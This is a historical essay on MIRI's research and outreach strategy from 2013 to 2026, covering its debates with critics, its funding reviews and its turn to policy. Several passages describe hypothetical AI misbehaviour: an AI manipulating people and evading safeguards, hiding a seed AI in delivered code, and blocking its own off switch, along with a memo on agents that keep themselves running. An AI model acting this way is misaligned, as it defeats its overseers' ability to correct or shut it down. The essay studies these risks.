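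Steinhardt instead saw a trade-off between technical research and outreach. The more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could add safety to a system. Building safety in from the start would need the least technical work but much more outreach, because someone would have to persuade the builders to do it. If he was right, MIRI's insistence on safety from the ground up was hard to reconcile with its retreat from outreach, unless MIRI or somebody it had already convinced was going to build the AI.

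Amodei thought the disagreement was essentially about transparency, meaning how hard it would be to see what an AI was doing inside and how much effort developers would put into it. Yudkowsky agreed that transparency mattered, and said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency had also turned out to be much easier. But he thought that more effort on transparency would not be enough, and that they disagreed about other things too, possibly including the fragility of human values. He was pessimistic about transparency because AI researchers had always looked first for methods that worked and only afterwards for ways to interpret them. He was less well informed about current methods. When he said that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

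### Whether better tools would help

Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems were real but thought it strange to attack them with pure theory in 2013. He expected that better AI would provide better tools for solving them and that researchers would be able to experiment on actual systems. He put the chance of solving the problems without such tools at close to zero.

He had in mind something like Google Maps, an AI that suggests a plan and leaves people to decide whether to follow it. Yudkowsky thought that people would follow plans they did not understand. They might ask for code to run a protein laboratory that could cure malaria, and get code that also contained the seed of another AI, labeled something like "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei answered that people could ask the AI to predict what would happen with and without the suspicious component, and the predictions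 would eventually diverge. Yudkowsky replied that a safety rule could defeat that check, for example a rule against looking more than a year ahead, meant to prevent long-term plans.

The two sides could keep inventing safeguards and ways around them. Yudkowsky called this a game of whack-a-mole, because almost any goal gives a powerful AI reasons to manipulate people and avoid restrictions. An AI with no goals might be safe, but he thought it would take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI because it could not help design itself. In MIRI's summary of the meeting, which all participants approved, he added that AI might advance too fast to leave time to use the better tools.

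That last argument best supports MIRI's plan. It holds even if Karnofsky is right about the tools, as long as there is a serious risk that they will arrive too late. But it supports any early work on safety, and gives no special reason to start with logic and decision theory.

### Who should do the work

Karnofsky also thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He thought it needed to become "a field like string theory", with many brilliant academics working independently, and that MIRI should spend more of its time on AI researchers such as those Steinhardt knew. Yudkowsky said he would find this more attractive if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without anyone learning to build an unsafe one five years earlier. He estimated that 90 percent of the work on Friendly AI was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard. Muehlhauser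 agreed that much of the dispute was about secrecy, since other people could use knowledge from that work to build an AI without such safeguards. The suggestion that MIRI was neglecting academics puzzled him, because he saw engaging them as a large part of his job.

Yudkowsky doubted that academics would make much progress anyway. He said that people who proposed designs for Friendly AI did not try to break them, as any computer security expert would. Karnofsky thought they did not take the subject seriously yet, and would criticize their own ideas once they did. Amodei pointed out that the evidence was circular, since all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, a field too small to have produced experts. Yudkowsky could not explain the pattern and said he trusted the observation more than any theory of it. The critics had the stronger argument, because casual remarks by people who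 have spent a few hours on a subject are poor evidence of what they could do in a few years.

Amodei and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much work MIRI had to do on a problem before handing it to academics. Amodei thought it would be enough to describe the problem in ordinary English and give reasons to care about it, because academics know how to turn such a description into mathematics. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to do between 50 and 80 percent of the work first.

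Yudkowsky asked for an AI that lets people switch it off. This is difficult because an AI trying to stack red blocks as high as possible will stack fewer if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Steinhardt first suggested a program that halts whenever a certain input changes to 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine, unrelated to the AI's goals. Steinhardt then suggested an AI that would pursue its goal as well as it could, subject to always obeying the switch. Such an AI could still put a hand in front of the switch before anyone pressed it, and Steinhardt agreed that it would.

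By the end of the conversation, Steinhardt understood the problem but thought it was too early to work on it, because solving it would first require progress on several others. A capable computer scientist needed a long conversation with the problem's author to understand it, which supports Yudkowsky. But Steinhardt also understood it without a formal statement, and formed an informed opinion about what to do next. MIRI's planned tutorials might have helped others do the same.

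### Starting from existing systems

Steinhardt gave Muehlhauser more practical advice in a January 2014 conversation, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. He said MIRI should begin with the autonomous systems that people already relied on. Such systems cause harm when poorly engineered, and people were coming to depend on them more, so he argued that somebody had to learn how to prevent unacceptable errors. People could agree with this without accepting the orthogonality thesis, which Steinhardt himself rejected. Researchers could then work up gradually to more complex systems.

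He also suggested the problem of how to write formal requirements that capture what people actually want. Computer scientists were fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but much worse at this. Few worked on it because it was so hard, and a good way to measure progress would attract more.

Muehlhauser agreed with much of it. He had already drafted a similar account, "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He was optimistic about program synthesis, the automatic construction of software that meets a specification, and thought it might be even more likely to help than MIRI's decision theory. He imagined an AI with a small, formally verified decision-making core, surrounded by whatever methods worked for vision and movement. Engineers had already done something similar with seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that runs beneath unverified software.

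His main reservation was that self-improving AI might be a different kind of problem. Engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and try again, but they might not get a second attempt with an AI cleverer than they are. He also doubted that Steinhardt's approach would lead researchers to the topics Yudkowsky considered useful, although it might lead them to some that he himself considered useful.

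Program synthesis does not appear in the June plan. Muehlhauser could defend leaving it out because it already received far more funding than explicit work on Friendly AI, so an extra dollar might achieve less there. But five months before he asked donors to fund more of MIRI's agenda, he was unsure that MIRI's agenda was the most promising one.

### Wei Dai's opposite objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often about AI strategy on Less Wrong, thought MIRI was doing too much technical research. He shared most of MIRI's assumptions, and Muehlhauser had asked for his comments on the 2013 strategy before publishing it. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), he argued that even investigating whether Friendly AI was feasible could be dangerous, because the researchers might become overconfident or too attached to their work, or might leave to start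 their own AI projects with what they had learned.

Wei Dai and Muehlhauser argued about this in the comments around September 2013. Dai thought that MIRI's mathematics would speed up AI in general and attract talented people who might end up making AI more powerful. He wanted MIRI to build a community that openly debated strategy, by holding strategy workshops and joining online discussions. He found it "crazy" that Yudkowsky and Shulman had worked out so much that they had never written down. Other people could neither build on their ideas nor check whether MIRI's own strategy was sound.

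Muehlhauser agreed about the unwritten ideas but said he had tried many times to get them onto paper. He argued that paying the two men more would not make them write faster, and that few people could interview them and write up the results well. He denied that MIRI neglected strategy, since most of its publications were about strategy. He added that new insights took a lot of work to produce. Bostrom's book had taken years, and Muehlhauser was not sure it contained any that would be new to insiders.

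Wei Dai replied that if Yudkowsky and Shulman were not going to write, MIRI had more reason to encourage others to do so, even if they began by rediscovering what insiders knew. He also thought Muehlhauser was inconsistent in regretting the unwritten ideas after playing down expository research in the 2013 strategy. Muehlhauser changed the published text to say that he doubted only the value of such work "of the kind we can easily purchase". As an experiment, he agreed to post some quick, unpolished thoughts on one strategic question to Less Wrong, and later judged that the experiment had failed. Wei Dai had proposed a sustained effort, so one post was a weak test of his proposal.

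When Wei Dai asked what the technical work had taught MIRI about strategy, Muehlhauser answered "very little so far". He still expected to learn what kinds of researchers the problem needed, how hard it was, and which parts MIRI could safely give to others. He also said that a non-profit had a "pretty slim" chance of building a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built some other kind, and that MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere. This makes Steinhardt's point about outreach more pressing, because if others were likely to build the AI, someone would have to persuade them to use MIRI's results.

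Wei Dai also asked how MIRI would get everyone it had attracted to the research to stop if it later decided that the work was doing more harm than good. Muehlhauser said he understood the concern and suggested that they discuss it in person with Yudkowsky. The June 2014 plan doesn't answer the question, though its tutorials, prizes and advertisements would attract many more people to the research.

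## What MIRI delivered and how it reversed the strategy, July 2014 to 2026

Muehlhauser reviewed the results early in 2015. MIRI had produced more mathematics, as he had planned, but it had recruited fewer people and raised less money than he wanted.

| Plan of June 2014 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More Friendly AI research | 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, against 10 in 2013 |
| Workshops for veterans, visits, time to write | One workshop in 2014 and eight visiting researchers |
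| Overview of the technical agenda | Published, along with a study guide |
| MIRIx | 14 active groups, with about 85 participants by early 2015 |
| New researchers | None until March 2015 |
| Book of Yudkowsky's Sequences | Delayed until March 2015 |
| $1.7 million in donations | $1,237,557 |

The count of papers is a rough measure. Seven of the ten from 2013 were unusually short, so output grew by more than the count did. But the 14 from 2014 include a series of blog posts and cover the whole year, including the months before the plan. One of the new papers was on "corrigibility", the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. Yudkowsky had discussed this with Steinhardt as the problem of the off switch.

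Recruiting went less well. Fallenstein and Soares had joined in April 2014, two months before the plan, and the next researcher, Patrick LaVictoire, started eleven months after them. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's review of the year that the research programme had grown less than he had aimed for, mostly because he had too few staff to start new recruiting projects. He did not mention tutorials, prizes or advertisements. The only UC Berkeley event he listed was a talk by Bostrom, and he did not mention the collaboration MIRI had been discussing. MIRI still wanted to offer prizes in 2016, when it told Open Philanthropy that it would like to spend $5 million on them if it ever had more money than it needed for its own researchers.

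Muehlhauser said donations fell short because he had decided, soon after setting the target, to work on recruiting instead. He still thought this was right. Since recruiting also fell short, the main constraint seems to have been a shortage of people to run the projects. In early 2015 MIRI began paying one contractor to look after the MIRIx groups and another to organize summer workshops.

### What the other groups' outreach achieved

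Muehlhauser had left outreach to others, and they did far more of it than MIRI had ever done. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a New York Times best-seller. That October, the blog Slate Star Codex described the book as based at least partly on MIRI's research and ideas. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk told the media they were worried about advanced AI. FLI held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico and prepared a programme of research grants. The website Edge.org, which asks well-known thinkers one question a year, made long-term AI risk its subject for 2015.

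Muehlhauser's division of labour worked, at least in its first year, and MIRI benefited directly. According to MIRI's review of 2015, the response to the book and the conference suggested that it could grow faster than it had planned.

It is less clear that the mathematics was winning over academics by itself, as he had hoped in 2013. Soares said in June 2015 that journals had rejected several of MIRI's papers because of their "weird AI motivation", and that until the previous year most people had seen such research as kooky. He expected less trouble from then on. If he was right, outreach had made academics more receptive to the mathematics, rather than the reverse.

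### Soares takes over

Muehlhauser left on 1 June 2015 for a research post at GiveWell, and Soares succeeded him. In MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), Muehlhauser wrote that he was proud of his team, that the research had "picked up significant momentum", and that he was as enthusiastic about MIRI's work as ever. He did not assess the June plan, but one would not expect him to criticize it in a farewell letter to supporters.

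The promotion took Soares away from research, leaving a research team of three, with a fourth due in August. MIRI published no new mid-year plan in 2015, but Soares described his intentions when he took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum ten days into the job. He wanted to expand the team and deal much more with mainstream academia. He would judge progress by counting papers, conferences, workshop participants and outsiders who produced technical results. He also listed progress on the core problems, but he called this "a very fuzzy metric", so MIRI still had no good way to measure the progress it cared about most.

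Wei Dai asked Soares how he could tell whether MIRI's work did more good than harm, since other people might use it to build an unsafe AI. Soares thought things could go well only if either somebody built an AI with the right goals, or the world coordinated on a very large scale to proceed slowly or take another route. He thought both would be hard, but the first was slightly more promising. He accepted that a good theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI closer. But he would rather have ten years and systems built on solid foundations than twenty years and systems built from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". The June plan had lacked this answer, which depends on the theory being one that AI developers would actually use.

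When someone else asked which part of reducing existential risk was most neglected, Soares named policy work and international coordination. MIRI made these its own priority eight years later.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews

Donors who took AI risk seriously still had trouble deciding whether MIRI was the right group to fund. Maxwell Fritz, a trader whom MIRI quoted in *Assessing our past and potential impact*, said he had "no idea" whether it was. Open Philanthropy tried to answer that question in 2016.

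It asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. MIRI sent five. Four were about logical uncertainty, or how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to prove. The fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. All five belonged to the theoretical agenda that MIRI had expanded under the 2014 plan and now called "Agent Foundations".

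Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed papers, but judged only the quality of the work. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially its relevance to safety. The fifth result, a method called "logical induction", was still confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

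Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on computer-checked proof, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

The advisors generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial to making AI safe. Some thought it would help but that progress would be difficult. They agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if AI transformed the world within 20 years and came from deep learning (the training of large neural networks).

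The finding on relevance is less secure than the one on quality. Eight outsiders contributed to the finding on quality, but the one on relevance came from Dewey and the advisors, and Steinhardt and Amodei had already argued against MIRI's approach in 2013. Open Philanthropy called its view of relevance "particularly tentative". Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others. But he had worked with MIRI on some of its best-known results, so he was not an outsider either.

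MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed unless they had much more discussion with its staff than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the mathematics. But the prediction doesn't fit well with the 2013 strategy, which favoured mathematics partly because outsiders could grasp a well-posed problem quickly.

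Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because its assessment of MIRI's research might be wrong, and partly because MIRI brought unusual ideas and new people into the field. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early role in explaining and publicizing the problem of giving an AI the right values, so it was partly paying MIRI for the kind of work MIRI had cut back. But it thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made many AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, which is a good argument for MIRI's decision to leave outreach to others.

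A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants for AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Most of its advisors' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it now saw a better case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One favourable review is weak evidence against the earlier ones, but it is enough for a funder willing to pay for long shots. Open Philanthropy's support eventually came to $15.9 million, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*.

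### The research push that "largely failed"

By then MIRI was moving its main effort elsewhere. In 2016 it had added a second agenda, on safe systems descended from current machine learning. In 2017 it began a third programme, which became its largest. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares described the part of this programme that most excited him as an attempt to find new, practical foundations for an AI that people could align. These foundations would not depend on gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections.

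The programme involved much more engineering than the one Muehlhauser had expanded in 2014, and MIRI kept most of it secret. Outsiders, whom MIRI had tried to draw in under the 2014 plan, could neither contribute to the new work nor check it.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory behind it was flawed. They stopped partly because they thought advanced AI might arrive before work at this pace could affect how people built it. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

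Soares's verdict therefore does not cover Agent Foundations, which had continued on a smaller scale. MIRI thought its most interesting public work of 2020 was theoretical work of this kind. Scott Garrabrant developed "Cartesian frames", a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner is considering.

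### The turn to policy and public argument

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and writing up its views. In 2023 it made policy and communications its priorities. Malo Bourgon, by then chief executive, gave two main reasons in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update: MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and its public arguments were getting a better reception than it had expected.

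The first reason was partly a response to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, which impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. These staff now found it more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Open Philanthropy's advisors had thought Agent Foundations was least likely to help in a scenario close to this one.

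Bourgon could cite several events of 2023 for the second reason. In *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking guests how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

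These events show that more people were willing to listen, but not that governments would act. Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. In its communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's update. She accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought MIRI's comparative advantage over the longer term was still research, the same argument Muehlhauser had used in 2013. She wanted MIRI to run more experiments and to make technical arguments to regulators and AI companies instead of philosophical ones to the public. A reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their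 slow progress was poor evidence that the problem was hopeless. This is a fair criticism of MIRI's pessimism about research in general, but MIRI was also worried about time, and no one can plan when a conceptual breakthrough will happen.

In 2024 MIRI also dropped its Agent Foundations team. One supporter of the research commented on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter that he had first thought this a very bad move. After talking to the team, he decided that it would do better in its own organization than in one "not hopeful about their work". MIRI explained to donors that year that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

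### The book and the campaign

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and reviewers disagreed sharply about it. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned. MIRI's technical governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

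Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI said it was too early to assess the effect with confidence, and it was looking for someone to measure which arguments worked. Muehlhauser had cut outreach in 2013 partly because it was unclear that more would achieve much. Twelve years later MIRI was spending millions of dollars a year on outreach and was only starting to measure its effects.

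MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, compared with $1.65 million in 2015. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, and did not know whether donors who had funded its mathematics would also fund a campaign. It raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. Returning donors gave 62 percent of the $1.8 million, so many earlier supporters had accepted the change. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two further gifts, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which helped to roughly triple MIRI's reserves.

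In 2026 MIRI started a daily news service, which it introduced in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). The service also covers jobs, privacy and robots, and MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will also read the argument about extinction. In the newspaper *The Hill*, MIRI called for the US government to lead a global halt. Its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. MIRI also compiled evidence that China is willing to engage on global AI governance, in a memo updated in October. Another memo warned that people might soon be unable to shut down AI agents that can keep themselves running.

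### Wei Dai's second look

MIRI's account of the change leaves room for a defence of its earlier choice: nobody could have known in 2013 how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying. Wei Dai rejected this defence in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He argued that the plan to build a world-altering Friendly AI was bad even on what people knew then, and gave five reasons:

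- MIRI was relying on its own novel and controversial philosophy of ethics.
- A small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden safety problem. If it was careful it would never switch the AI on, and if it did switch it on it would be reckless.
- Success would have given a few people enormous power.
- Most of the world would not have agreed to let MIRI do it.
- The plan encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for calls to slow down to get attention.

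Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued the other side, partly as devil's advocate. He thought the first four problems would arise no matter who built a superintelligence, and that an international project would probably handle them no better. MIRI had always argued that its plan was very bad but the alternatives were worse, so listing the plan's faults could not refute that argument. Dai proposed instead to delay AI and first raise human intelligence, for example through embryo selection. Byrnes replied that more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI research as well as safety research.

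Byrnes is right that Dai needs an alternative to compare against, but Dai had long recommended slowing AI down, which MIRI now also prefers. Dai's argument about hidden problems is also stronger than Byrnes acknowledges, because many independent experts who can inspect a project are more likely to find its mistakes than a small team that keeps its work secret.

The first four reasons apply more to Yudkowsky's ambition than to the June 2014 plan. Muehlhauser already thought that a non-profit had only a slim chance of building a Friendly AI first, and Soares said in 2015 that MIRI was not trying to build one. Another commenter, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembered their strategy as making technical progress, creating a public field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly.

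For his fifth reason, Dai cited events before 2013. He noted that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, first heard the idea of human-level AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes doubted that DeepMind's founders had ever seen MIRI as a competitor. He thought that if MIRI had sped up the race, it had done so by telling people how important superintelligence would be. Dai himself had urged the institute in 2004 to put more resources into publicizing the dangers.
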